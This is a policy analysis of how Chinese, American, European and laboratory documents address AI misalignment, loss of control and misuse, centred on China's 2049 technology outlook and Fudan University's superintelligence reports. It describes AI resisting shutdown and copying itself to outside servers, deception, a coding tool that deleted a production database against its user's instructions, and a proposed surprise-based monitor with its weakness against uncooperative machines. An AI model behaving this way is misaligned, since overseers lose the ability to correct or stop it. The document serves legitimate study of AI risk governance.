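# How national technology roadmaps treat AI misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk: China, the United States, Europe and the AI laboratories

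## What kinds of document are being compared, and what counts as addressing a risk?

A national technology roadmap sets out how a government, or a body it funds, expects a technology to develop and what it plans to do about it. For artificial intelligence (AI), these documents include forecasts to mid-century, national plans with spending priorities, lists of risks with recommended precautions, and laws. Many now deal with very large-scale dangers. At a British summit in November 2023, China, the United States and the European Union all signed the Bletchley Declaration on risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time. The companies that build such systems publish their own safety policies.

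Attention to these dangers varies even within one country. In a report on technology in 2049, Chinese researchers with state backing forecast superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) but barely discuss losing control of it. Yet China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), guided the writing of an AI Safety Governance Framework that names loss of control as a danger. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework also suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Neither document can be taken as the Chinese view of AI risk, because their writers had different jobs. The key Chinese words also have several meanings, so a comparison needs definitions and a few rules first.

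### The risks

The International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, offers the nearest thing to a shared vocabulary. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including a panel of advisers nominated by governments and international organisations. China has a nominee in both editions. The United States had one in 2025 but is not among the countries listed in the 2026 edition. The report recommends no policies, and no government has to accept its terms.

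**Misalignment** means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, so the agent learned to go to that place rather than to collect the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A poorly chosen target can have a similar effect. In another experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right, but not right more often.

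**Loss of control** is harder to define. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 glossary keeps that wording, but the 2026 chapter on loss of control describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, had asked whether the older wording covered a situation from which people could recover, but only at enormous expense, and the new wording does cover it.

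Loss of control is called active when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by copying themselves to outside servers and resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop overseeing a system even though it does nothing to resist them. For example, a government might hand its welfare decisions to a system so fast and opaque that officials stop checking them, and after some years nobody can take the work back. The 2025 edition describes both kinds but concentrates on the active one. The 2026 edition moves passive loss of control to a footnote and a glossary entry, and covers some similar scenarios in a chapter on human autonomy. It also drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to narrow its scope, so a topic's absence does not necessarily mean that it is now considered less important.

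European regulators use a looser definition of loss of control than the Safety Report does. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues tested the two definitions on a real incident, in which an AI coding tool wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The incident arguably fits the European wording because the user could not reliably direct the tool, but it does not fit the Safety Report's because regaining control was simple. A bill before the US Senate is broader still and counts it as a form of loss of control whenever a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". The Safety Report's narrower definition works better for comparing documents, because many ordinary software faults would qualify under the broader ones.

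**Misuse** means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The standard example is a terrorist group that develops a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

The remaining terms describe the scale of harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a **catastrophic risk** as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths. An engineered pandemic could cause that many deaths. An **existential risk** is a catastrophic risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, as extinction would. The scale of harm is separate from its cause. Misuse can be catastrophic even when every AI system involved does exactly what its user asks, and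 loss of control is not necessarily catastrophic. Bengio points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. A government may therefore write at length about catastrophic misuse without mentioning loss of control.

The Safety Report and EU law define "systemic risk" differently. In the Safety Report, the term covers broad social effects such as job losses, and loss of control is classed separately, under malfunctions. In EU law, it covers large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including loss of control.

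### Types of document

The documents fall into six types.

| Type | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology outlook | Academies, research institutes, advisory bodies | Usually nobody | Forecasting technologies ten or more years ahead |
| National strategy or plan | Governments, and in China also the Communist Party | The ministries and agencies that receive tasks in it | Setting goals, spending priorities and timetables |
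| Risk framework | Regulators, standards bodies | Nobody directly | Listing risks and recommending measures, often as groundwork for standards |
| Binding law or regulation | Legislatures, regulators | Companies and other parties within its scope | Imposing duties that the state can enforce |
| Leader's speech | A head of state or government, with staff | Nobody directly, though officials and companies look to it for guidance | Signalling priorities at home and abroad |
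| Laboratory safety framework | An AI developer | The developer itself, in most places voluntarily | Tying dangerous capabilities to safeguards |

In a laboratory safety framework, the company usually promises that if a model reaches a certain capability, it will put a certain safeguard in place before going further. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

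The boundaries between these types can shift. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of the laboratories' voluntary practice into legal requirements. Risk frameworks can also develop into firmer requirements, and Sheehan and Singer expect this to happen much faster in China than in the United States, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a comparable non-binding AI Risk Management Framework. Four months after the first version of the Chinese framework, the committee behind it had already drafted a map of the technical standards needed to carry it out.

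### How authority runs in China

In China the rank of the issuing body matters as much as the type of document. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, the government's cabinet, rank highest and set the general direction. The State Council issued the country's main AI development plan in 2017. The plan was meant mostly to encourage the industry, but it also included a rough timetable for regulation up to 2030.

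Ministries and the CAC turn direction into rules. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) sorts the main Chinese documents by issuing body. The CAC and ministries jointly issued the binding rules on recommendation algorithms (2021) and on synthetic images, audio and text (2022). An expert committee connected to the Ministry of Science and Technology issued only principles and ethical norms. Technical standards come from a still lower tier, particularly TC260, a committee under the CAC that released the AI Safety Governance Framework with the national computer emergency response centre.

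Academies, universities and think tanks can only advise, but their advice carries weight. Sheehan (2024) reports in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that academics largely staff the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and that senior scientists often have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts, while company executives have a weaker one. Wen Gao, who wrote in 2021 about the dangers of self-improving AI, has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership.

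In China, a statement about AI carries more weight when a higher-ranking body issues it. In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee called for AI to remain under human control. Sheehan regards that text as one ministry's soft law, not necessarily a reflection of the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi Jinping gave the principle the top leadership's endorsement by putting nearly the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2024 a Central Committee plenum, which sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI safety. That call mattered much more than the expert committee's, although it was less specific.

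### *Anquan*, *kekong* and "control"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mislead in translation because it means both "safety" and "security", and official translators have to choose one. In the English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, it appears as "safety" in the title and as "security" in the opening principle, which puts "equal emphasis on development and security". Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context leaves the meaning open.

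Because of this ambiguity, when a Chinese company announces that its model has passed AI safety tests, much of what it has demonstrated may be political caution. The article on Chinese standards in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes rules that the CAC released in March 2025 under the heading of AI *anquan*. The rules list 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values" come first, though some of the others match international practice. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the rules, tests whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

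*Anquan* does not always mean censorship, and the surrounding text is usually the best available evidence of its meaning. The 2024 plenum placed AI *anquan* after food and drug safety and biosecurity, in a passage on disasters and public safety, and dealt with online content elsewhere. Sheehan infers from this that the Party had large-scale physical threats in mind, although an official explainer later made this less clear by citing employment and privacy.

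*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", has an even wider range of meanings. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference, notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. None of these meanings concerns a machine that escapes its operators. The third was in use by 2014, when Chinese regulators required "secure and controllable" systems in banks. According to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017), this meant Chinese-owned intellectual property for certain products, a controllable supply chain and government-certified encryption. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) records industry ministry officials using the word in the same way, arguing that foreign networks tend not to be controllable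 and that China must build its own.

*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is more specific. Xi used it in his speech at the 2026 conference, in what Arcesati identifies as his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She doubts that it shows a concern with misalignment as researchers abroad understand it. An essay published the day before the speech in the Party's leading theory journal suggests a broader idea that includes preserving human judgement and power. This is closer to passive than to active loss of control, and a reader looking only for rogue machines would miss it.

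English phrases can also mislead. The second version of China's framework warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This is a misuse risk, because the danger is that terrorists obtain the knowledge, but a keyword search for "loss of control" would classify it as misalignment.

### A five-step scale

Documents can address a risk to different degrees. The scale below has five steps, each illustrated by an invented sentence about loss of control.

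| Step | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not mentioned | "By 2045 machine intelligence will surpass human experts in every science." |
| 1 | Named | "Advanced AI may bring unemployment, fraud and loss of human control." |
| 2 | Mechanism described | "A system that pursues a task may resist shutdown, because shutdown would leave the task unfinished." |
| 3 | Measures proposed | "Developers should build a shutdown mechanism that the model cannot reach." |
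| 4 | Duties or thresholds set | "If a model copies itself to outside servers in testing, its developer must halt deployment and notify the regulator within 72 hours." |

Each risk gets its own score, which is the highest step the text reaches. The steps need not build on each other, since a law can impose a duty without explaining the mechanism behind it. A call for "controllable" AI scores nothing for loss of control unless the context shows that the word means human control over the behaviour of AI systems.

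Step 2 is harder than it may seem, even for specialists, so a government planner who names the risk without going further is not unusually evasive. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for accounts of how an AI system could bring about a particular outcome. They found 40 such scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, and only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

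The scale records how far a text goes, not whether its measures would work or whether anyone follows them. Scores can be compared fairly only between documents of the same type. An outlook cannot impose duties, so the absence of step 4 is not evidence of its writers' opinions, whereas its absence from a law on frontier AI reflects a choice. Step 4 in a statute means that the state can punish a breach, while in a laboratory's framework it is a promise that the company can usually rewrite. The 2049 report should therefore be compared with another country's long-range outlook, and the Chinese regulator's framework with something like NIST's. The two Chinese documents differ in author, purpose and audience, so the gap between them cannot by itself show how seriously China takes the danger.

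## What does China's 2049 technology report say about the risks of superintelligence?

*Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049* (科技预见与未来愿景2049) forecasts superintelligence but, judging by published summaries, does not discuss people losing control of it. The concerns it raises are about what the technology is for and who benefits from it. Yang Yuliang, a former president of Fudan University, presented the report at the annual Tengchong Scientists Forum on 6 December 2025.

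CGTN (2025), China's English-language state broadcaster, lists six contributors: the forum's own centre, Huawei's Strategic Research Institute, the China Mobile Research Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tencent Research Institute and the innovation centre of the State Power Investment Corporation, a state-owned electricity company. Scientists and industry experts from these bodies held discussions for about a year.

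Only people who attended the conference could get the full report, according to Steven Boykey Sidley's Daily Maverick column *Crossed Wires*. Sidley worked from summaries. The fullest public account is *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049*, by the technology analyst Rui Ma, who read the English edition. Ma condenses 91 pages into a long article, so the report may cover topics that the article omits.

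### The road to superintelligence

The report has ten "visions" of future technology, ten scenes showing how daily life and industry might change, and three closing reflections. The first vision covers AI, and the others cover robots, flying cars, digital copies of cities, computing, communications, materials, fusion energy, medicine, and settlements in space and the deep sea. Most of the visions include dated milestones, and the report grades AI progress from level 1 to level 5.

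The table follows Ma's summary. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user with little supervision.

| Date | Artificial intelligence | Related forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Levels 1 and 2: specialised agents raise productivity but handle only narrow tasks | Research institutions buy most general-purpose robots |
| 2030 | Level 3: early AGI prototypes become part of core industrial work | More than 200 billion agents exist; networks repair about 80% of common faults themselves |
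| 2035 | Level 4: AI becomes partly able to evolve by itself, and employment changes significantly | About 30% of households begin to consider buying a robot |
| 2049 | Level 5: superintelligence surpasses the human brain | Robots are as common as smartphones; networks link trillions of agents |

At level 5, AI would make discoveries that might take people decades. CGTN describes this as AI passing the "technological singularity", the point at which machine progress becomes too fast for people to foresee its results. The writers expect people to stay involved through two-way brain–computer interfaces. In their account, superintelligence strengthens human thought, creativity and decision-making without replacing human agency. The summaries present the interfaces as a way to extend human abilities, not as a method of control. They do not explain what would happen if the person and the machine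 had different goals.

### Why the writers think AI needs a body

The 2035 milestone rests on the claim that AGI requires robots. According to Ma, the writers argue that AGI depends on self-evolution, meaning that a system develops new abilities by itself, and that this cannot happen in a purely digital environment. In their view, a system has to act in the physical world, where it can feel force and temperature, run into obstacles and learn by trial and error under uncertain conditions.

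The vision for robots identifies three obstacles: clumsy hands, a poor sense of touch and too little training data. It predicts that future robots will run on models that combine vision, touch, language and action. Robots already in use would collect data to improve the models, and better models would increase robot sales.

The dates do not fit this argument very well, because if AGI requires self-evolution, the AGI prototypes of 2030 arrive five years before even a partial form of that ability. The report may be using "prototype" loosely. Huawei has since repeated the main idea in its own report on 2035. *华为最新报告提出“通往智能世界的十大关键命题”* (Zhao Guangli, 2026) reports that Huawei considers the physical world a necessary part of the path to AGI, alongside work on language and science.

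The claim that AI needs a body to improve itself matters for safety whether or not it is correct. If it is correct, AI systems would keep changing after they left the laboratory, in factories and homes. Tests before release would then reveal less about how a robot might behave a year later, and a failed experiment could injure someone. If the claim is wrong, self-evolution could come well before 2035, inside a data centre where few outsiders would notice it. The Chinese scientist Wen Gao wrote in 2021 about the dangers of self-improving AI, but the summaries of the 2049 report present self-evolution only as a milestone.

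### Two hundred billion agents

The forecast for 2030 amounts to more than 20 agents for every person alive. In the vision for communications, agents would become the main users of the internet, as people were in the eras of the personal computer and the mobile phone, and would coordinate resources and operations autonomously. By 2049, networks would continually learn what users want and decide how to allocate capacity.

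Other parts of the report extend this autonomy to essential services. In Ma's summary of the energy vision, energy, transport and information networks run as one autonomous, coordinated system by 2049. Algorithmic governance replaces manual oversight in the scene about finance, and agents handle schedules, logistics and basic services for individuals in the scene about daily life.

These are roughly the conditions for passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing AI systems. The writers present them as progress, though they keep some role for people. In the finance scene AI "assists" with monitoring and compliance, and elsewhere it supports human judgement. But supervising trillions of agents would be hard even if they all worked as intended, and Ma's summary contains no proposal for doing it.

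### What the writers worry about

The report does raise ethical concerns. Ma finds questions about human value, privacy, dignity and inclusion, and about how to guide technologies responsibly as they merge. The writers warn against undermining people's dignity and widening social gaps. In three closing reflections, they call for embracing an intelligent society, for "tech for good" with people at the centre, and for systems thinking and open collaboration.

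Ma notes that the report does not define the limits of "good" in a way that is easy to apply. A robot maker trying to follow the principle would learn that its products should respect dignity, but not which products to withhold or what to test. Many statements of AI ethics have the same problem, though it is more excusable in a document that looks 24 years ahead than in a regulation.

Ma was most struck by how little hesitation the report contains. It names superintelligence, advanced gene editing and deep integration of humans with machines as plausible long-term developments. It spends little time on whether to pursue them and does not call for a pause, a slowdown or a ban on any line of research. Ma infers an assumption that many of these abilities will keep advancing anyway, so the useful debate is about how to shape and govern them.

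The assumption that superintelligence is coming regardless does not explain the silence on loss of control. If anything, it gives writers more reason to ask how people will keep control of superintelligence. A writer can also reject calls to slow down and still describe the danger at length. The absence of calls for a pause is therefore less informative than Ma's broader finding that the writers express concern through purpose and intent and do not give prominence to worst cases.

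Sidley also reports that the document lacks the usual worry about AI safety, but he had not seen the full text, so his remark adds little to Ma's.

### Scoring the report

Judging by the summaries, the report scores 0 for loss of control on the five-step scale. The closest passage is the assurance that AI will amplify human abilities and not replace human agency. This describes a hoped-for result without mentioning that people might fail to achieve it. The phrases "people at the centre" and "guide responsibly" fall short for the same reason, as would a general call for "controllable" AI.

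Misalignment also scores 0. The summaries describe systems that evolve by themselves but do not mention that such systems might acquire goals their developers did not intend. Misuse scores 0 because none of the summaries mentions criminals, terrorists or hostile states using the technologies. Catastrophic and existential risk also score 0. CGTN quotes Yang on "civilization-level impact", but he was describing the promise of the ten visions. Privacy, dignity and inequality would each reach step 1 if the scale covered them.

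The score of zero for loss of control could be wrong, since a single sentence on the subject anywhere in the report's 91 pages would raise it to 1. A score above 1 is less likely, because Ma paid close attention to the report's treatment of risk and would probably have mentioned an account of how control might fail or a proposed safeguard.

The score rates this document, not its contributors' knowledge. Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a framework for severe risks from frontier models, including loss of control, earlier in 2025. According to Zhao, Huawei's 2026 report lists security and privacy for autonomous agents as one of ten key problems. An institute at Yang's former university co-published a study of the risks of superintelligence in July 2026, according to CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026).

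### Andrew Yao's warning at the same forum

At the forum, Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, did warn of a large-scale danger from AI, which was that malicious users could turn to large language models for help in synthesising harmful DNA sequences. Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Scientists Discuss Future of Science and AI*, report that he also proposed countering this by combining biology and cryptography in safe DNA screening systems that protect privacy.

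Screening means that a company checks an order for synthetic DNA against known dangerous sequences before making the DNA. Customers may not want to reveal their designs, and a public list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. Cryptographic methods can compare an order with the list without revealing either.

Yao's warning applies to the report's vision for medicine. According to Ma's summary, gene editing will have become a biological programming language by 2049, able to produce new functional proteins. Someone could also use a tool that powerful to make a toxin, but the summary describes only medical uses.

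On the five-step scale, Yao's talk would reach step 3 for misuse, because he described a mechanism and proposed a measure. It would score nothing for loss of control, because the AI system in his example does what its user asks. His talk cannot raise the report's own score, but it does show that the organisers were willing to include a serious misuse risk in the programme. Another speaker, the quantum physicist Pan Jianwei, predicted that quantum computing combined with AI would make it possible to surpass human intelligence. Sun and Zhao record no warning from him about this.

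### How official is it?

The Chinese state helped to organise the forum and publicised the report. Three senior scientists proposed the forum in 2022, and the Yunnan provincial government and the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national body for scientific societies, became its hosts. *五载弦歌不辍 奏响科学强音* (Yunnan Daily, 2026), an article on the forum's fifth year, says the forum aims to promote scientific exchange, serve national strategy and develop the region, and credits it with 1,571 projects to bring investment and talent to the province.

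Ding Zhongli, a vice chairman of the national legislature's Standing Committee, and Wang Ning, the Communist Party secretary of Yunnan, spoke at the forum's 2025 opening, according to CAST's *Tengchong Scientists Forum 2025 Opens in Yunnan* (2025). Their reported remarks were about the forum and the province's plans for science, not the 2049 report.

In state media, CGTN wrote that "China unveiled" the report and called it the country's first comprehensive effort to describe long-term technological prospects. Yunnan Daily called it the first systematic picture of future technology produced in China. But Ma advises reading it as the view of one organised group of contributors, not as an official position.

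Ma's reading is the better one. The description of the report as China's first concerns its scope and is not evidence of its authority. CGTN's list of contributors does not include any ministry, the State Council or the Party's Central Committee. CAST (2026) lists the report in its newsletter among the forum's own releases, next to several "top ten" lists of achievements and cooperation programmes, and reports separately on the agreements that the provincial government signed. *Global Scientists Gather in SW China's Tengchong to Drive Innovation* (2025), a news item on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, accurately calls the document a "technology outlook report". In the Chinese hierarchy, it belongs with advice from academies and research institutes. It carries some weight because state companies and a government-backed laboratory helped to write it, but it is not binding.

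Sidley considers the document much closer to a national programme. He compares it to a project plan and a 24-year construction schedule, in which the state sets the goal and mobilises the market to reach it. The format partly supports this reading. Many milestones have dates and some have numbers, such as solid-state batteries that store about 800 watt-hours per kilogram by 2035. Several contributors also work in the industries they write about, and the date has political meaning because 2049 is the centenary of the People's Republic.

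However, a project plan also assigns work and funding, and the summaries mention no budget, no responsible agency and no consequence for missing a date. Some of the milestones are not tasks that anyone could carry out, such as 30% of households beginning to consider buying a robot. Yang said that many of the visions were at an early stage and that he hoped experts around the world would help produce detailed predictions for each field, which suggests that the report is not a finished schedule.

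Sidley also describes the eighth vision differently from CGTN and Ma. He says it is the decarbonisation of industry through high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, which use nuclear fission, while they say it is commercial fusion. He may have relied on a summary that stressed a different part of the chapter, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat his broader conclusions with caution.

Another weakness of his contrast between the two countries is that it compares a Chinese outlook with Western lawmaking. He sets the 2049 report beside debates in the US Congress and the EU's AI Act, and concludes that China focuses on goals while the West focuses on risks. He leaves out China's own regulators, whose AI Safety Governance Framework already named loss of control as a danger in 2024.

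### The December 2026 report

On 5 December 2026, the forum released another report with 2049 in its title, 《科技愿景2049——探析AGI时代的变革》, roughly "Technology Vision 2049: Exploring the Changes of the AGI Era" (Xinhua, *2026腾冲科学家论坛开幕 多项重磅成果发布*, 2026). It contains ten imagined futures after a breakthrough to AGI and ten directions for action. Xinhua does not call it a new edition of the 2025 report. It seems to be a sequel, since AGI was one milestone within one of the ten visions in 2025 and is now the starting point for the whole document.

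The new report's ten directions for action are the part most likely to affect its score. The 2025 report, as summarised, had principles but no measures against loss of control. The ten directions, meant for a world with AGI, could include testing, shutdown mechanisms or rules for self-improving systems, and any of these would take the new report to step 3. They could equally be investment priorities. Xinhua's short notice does not list them, so the report cannot yet be scored.

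The theme of the forum's AI session, held the same day, was autonomous agents. The local propaganda department's account, which Xinhua published as *2026腾冲科学家论坛人工智能论坛举行* (2026), covers a new platform for scientific research, 14 demonstration projects, computing power and an AI service that gathers news and policy analysis for officials. It also reports that invited experts spoke about AI theory, brain-inspired computing and autonomous agents, but it does not mention risk.

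## Do other long-range outlooks, Chinese and Western, discuss AI risk?

Long-range outlooks from China's scientific academies mostly treat AI safety as an engineering problem or leave it out, but two reports from Fudan University in Shanghai discuss superintelligence that resists shutdown. American and British government outlooks also mention AI escaping control, though the American one does so only in a few lines. How a document treats AI risk seems to depend more on its purpose than on its country.

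### Safety in the academies' lists

In October 2026 a working group of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published "Toward 2035: 20 fundamental scientific problems in artificial intelligence" in the Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026), the academy's think-tank journal for strategic research. The news portal Sina reprinted the full list in *中科院提出20个人工智能基础科学问题 瞄准通用AI底层理论* (2026). Fifteen of the problems concern what other disciplines, from mathematics to psychology, can contribute to the theory of AI. The other five start from difficult uses of AI, such as modelling living systems.

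Problem 12 on the list concerns the safety, trustworthiness and controllability of complex intelligent systems. The working group wants to find out how and under what conditions dangerous outputs emerge, and to develop training and testing methods that build safety constraints into a model. "Controllable" refers to the behaviour of AI agents whose inner workings people cannot observe. This is enough for step 1 on loss of control, but the problem is about unreliable systems and does not mention systems that people cannot bring back under control.

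The term "alignment" also appears, but with a different meaning. Problems 4 and 13 call for "cognitive alignment", which in context seems to mean a shared understanding that lets people and machines work together. Neither mentions an AI system with goals its developers did not intend. Problem 14 proposes systems that monitor and correct their own reasoning as a route to trustworthy AGI. Such a system might catch its own mistakes, but if it had the wrong goals, it would check its reasoning against those goals.

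The working group pays some attention to misuse. Problem 17 covers cyberattack and defence by large models and agents working together, with the goal of developing a theory for automated defences. Problem 19 is about enabling people to design molecules and cells by describing them in ordinary language. It calls for ethical and safety norms but does not mention that someone could design a pathogen this way.

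A list of research problems does not cover everything the academy worries about. In 2025 the same journal ran a special column on AI and public security, with articles on AI crime, algorithm safety and robot security.

CAST, which co-hosts the forum behind the 2049 report, publishes its own list of major problems each year. The 2025 list included "new theories and protective frameworks for AI security from a cryptographic perspective". People's Daily Online's *China releases list of key science, engineering challenges amid tech push* (2025) lists this first among the ten problems in frontier science, but CAST's journal, Science & Technology Review (2025), lists it sixth, after mathematics, physics, chemistry and earth science, so the order probably reflects field rather than urgency.

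The cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun explained the nomination by saying that cryptography can protect private data inside AI systems, and that "provable security", a mathematical proof that certain attacks cannot succeed, could help against deepfakes. Wang said this would keep AI "reliable, safe and controllable". The dangers in this explanation come from people who steal data or fake images, not from the AI system itself.

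AI security was missing from CAST's list a year later. Science and Technology Daily (2026) printed all 30 items, and the closest is a new approach to designing resilient digital networks in the AI era. Its absence is weak evidence of declining interest, because the selection depends heavily on who makes the nominations. A single cryptographer can get AI security onto such a list, and it can drop off when nobody nominates it. Xinhua's *Chinese sci-tech association issues major sci-tech questions, challenges for 2026* (2026) reports that 70 scientists put forward 84 proposals, and that 23 academicians and experts helped choose among them.

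The Chinese Academy of Engineering's 2025 list is much longer, with 297 technologies that the academy expects to become prominent within five to ten years. China Daily's *Chinese Academy of Engineering unveils list of key emerging AI technologies* (2025) mentions "super general-purpose agents" among them. The article names no safety technology, but it gives only about a dozen examples, too few to score the whole list.

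### "Safety" as freedom from foreign suppliers

The title of the same academy's 2021 strategic study refers to a strategy for AI *anquan* and for AI that is "independent and controllable" (自主可控). In the study's article on core software and hardware, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2021) use these terms to discuss China's dependence on foreign technology. They warn that the supply chain is "uncontrollable" and insecure because Chinese chip designers rely on foreign tools, chip manufacturing is two generations behind, and AI developers build on foreign open-source software. They propose domestic production, with major breakthroughs by 2025 and a world-leading position by 2035.

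More recent work in the academy's journal does deal with how AI systems fail. *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI in critical infrastructure can withstand attacks, recover and improve afterwards.

Two more lists fit the pattern. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the national science foundation published *中国信息科学2035发展战略* (2023), a strategy for information science to 2035. Its 15 priorities include basic AI theory and network security but not AI safety, though the experts finished the underlying study in February 2021, before chatbots made AI safety prominent. The Pujiang Innovation Forum's ten basic scientific questions of September 2026 include the mathematical and physical foundations of AI. ScienceNet (2026) reports that the aim of this question is efficient, "highly controllable" AI, based on principles instead of trial and error. The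 chemist Zhao Dongyuan said at the launch that there was no need to be anxious about AI, because it would ultimately serve people.

### Fudan's warnings about superintelligence

*ASI: Minority Report* (Yang, 2025), by a team led by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng, takes a very different view. It argues that superintelligence is no longer only science fiction and is becoming a practical problem. The "minority" are the people who consider superintelligence feasible. The summary describes systems that copy or preserve themselves when people try to shut them down, systems whose own logic takes them beyond human limits, and self-awareness that leads to the collapse of civilisation.

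Yang compared four possible defences in a journal article that September, *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*. The first is Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain the world without acting on it, which Yang says many consider too idealistic. The second is superalignment, or aligning a superintelligence with human values, which requires the weaker party to control the stronger. The third is to feed models synthetic data until their performance collapses, which would slow the arrival of superintelligence. The fourth is to weaken a superintelligence through distillation, which normally means training one model on another's outputs.

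Yang proposes that a superintelligence should treat humans as ends. If people order it to shut down, it should comply, and should not talk them out of the order or copy itself elsewhere. This describes the desired behaviour clearly, but a system that had reliably adopted the principle would already be aligned on the most important point. The article's abstract does not explain how developers would instil the principle or check that the system had adopted it.

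Yang, Chen and colleagues published the second Fudan report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, in July 2026. They call the danger of superintelligence "existential", by which they usually mean a change in how people exist, and rarely extinction. Drawing on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, they argue that people are formed within shared spaces, from a couple to a nation, and that AI is creating new ones. They call the resulting instability "spherical risk". They think nobody can calculate its probability as one might for an accident, because it develops inside the relationship between people and machines.

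Their main example is a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and took his own life two months later. His father has sued Google. The case supports their claim that harm can build up over many conversations, but it is weaker support for a theory of superintelligence because Gemini was an ordinary commercial chatbot.

Yang and colleagues also discuss loss of control in the usual sense. They ask whether humanity can "retain overall control" when facing superintelligent agents, and they list self-replication and deception among the risks.

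### A contract with a superintelligence

Their answer is a contract between people and machines, which people can keep revising. It begins with a monitor that looks for situations the existing rules do not cover. For each piece of text xᵢ, the monitor compares how surprised two models are, the one in use and a fixed reference model. The measure of surprise is the negative log-likelihood, L, which is high when a model considered the text improbable. The monitor adds up the differences:

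F = Σ [L_current(xᵢ) − L_reference(xᵢ)]

If F, the "moral friction", exceeds a threshold that people have set, the system stops acting and begins a review. For example, one rule might require a robot to break down a door to rescue someone while another forbids damaging property. In ordinary logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The reviewing module therefore uses a logic with four truth values, which lets it label the conflict "both" and set it aside. A small language model then explains the conflict in plain language to a committee of philosophers, lawyers and AI scientists, with public participation. The committee's ruling becomes a new rule for the system.

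The writers set targets of catching more than 90% of moral conflicts and successfully explaining more than 95% of them to the committee. They plan to go from preparation to worldwide use in three years. But F measures surprise, not moral difficulty. A familiar kind of fraud might not surprise the model, while a harmless poem in an unusual style could set off the alarm. The design also depends on the system stopping when the monitor signals it to, so it offers little protection against a machine that resists shutdown, though it could help a cooperative one with a dilemma.

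For the longer term, the writers propose an "Ethicist AI" that would interpret the contract and call everyone together when the contract needed changing. A person who refused all AI enhancement would have the same voting weight as a superintelligence. They argue that with unequal votes the contract would become a command, and people would be too weak to enforce it. Yet the same weakness would prevent people from enforcing a contract with equal votes. The writers partly concede this in their conclusion, where they imagine humanity signing and then discovering that every line "remains open to reinterpretation".

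They also want governments to act early, and illustrate this with the ancient story of the physician Bian Que, who warns a duke about an illness while it is still in the skin. The duke ignores him until it reaches the bone marrow, where no treatment works. For AI, they propose ethical guidelines at the skin stage and stricter rules as the risk deepens. They leave legal action for the bone marrow stage, when the physician in the story runs away, which seems too late for a risk that may be irreversible.

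Elsewhere the report is more like the academies' lists. It says the ultimate purpose of its analysis of AI ethics is to build a country strong in science and technology. It sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation, and classes value alignment, like privacy, as a problem that engineers can solve and that is unlikely to cause a social crisis. This is hard to reconcile with the report's warnings about superintelligence.

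### What standing the Fudan reports have

Both reports are non-binding academic advice, not government policy. Twelve researchers wrote the second. Their advisers included scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, through whom its ideas could reach official discussions. The researchers say new ethics review measures from the industry ministry and nine other departments made their work more urgent, but this does not mean the ministry endorsed it.

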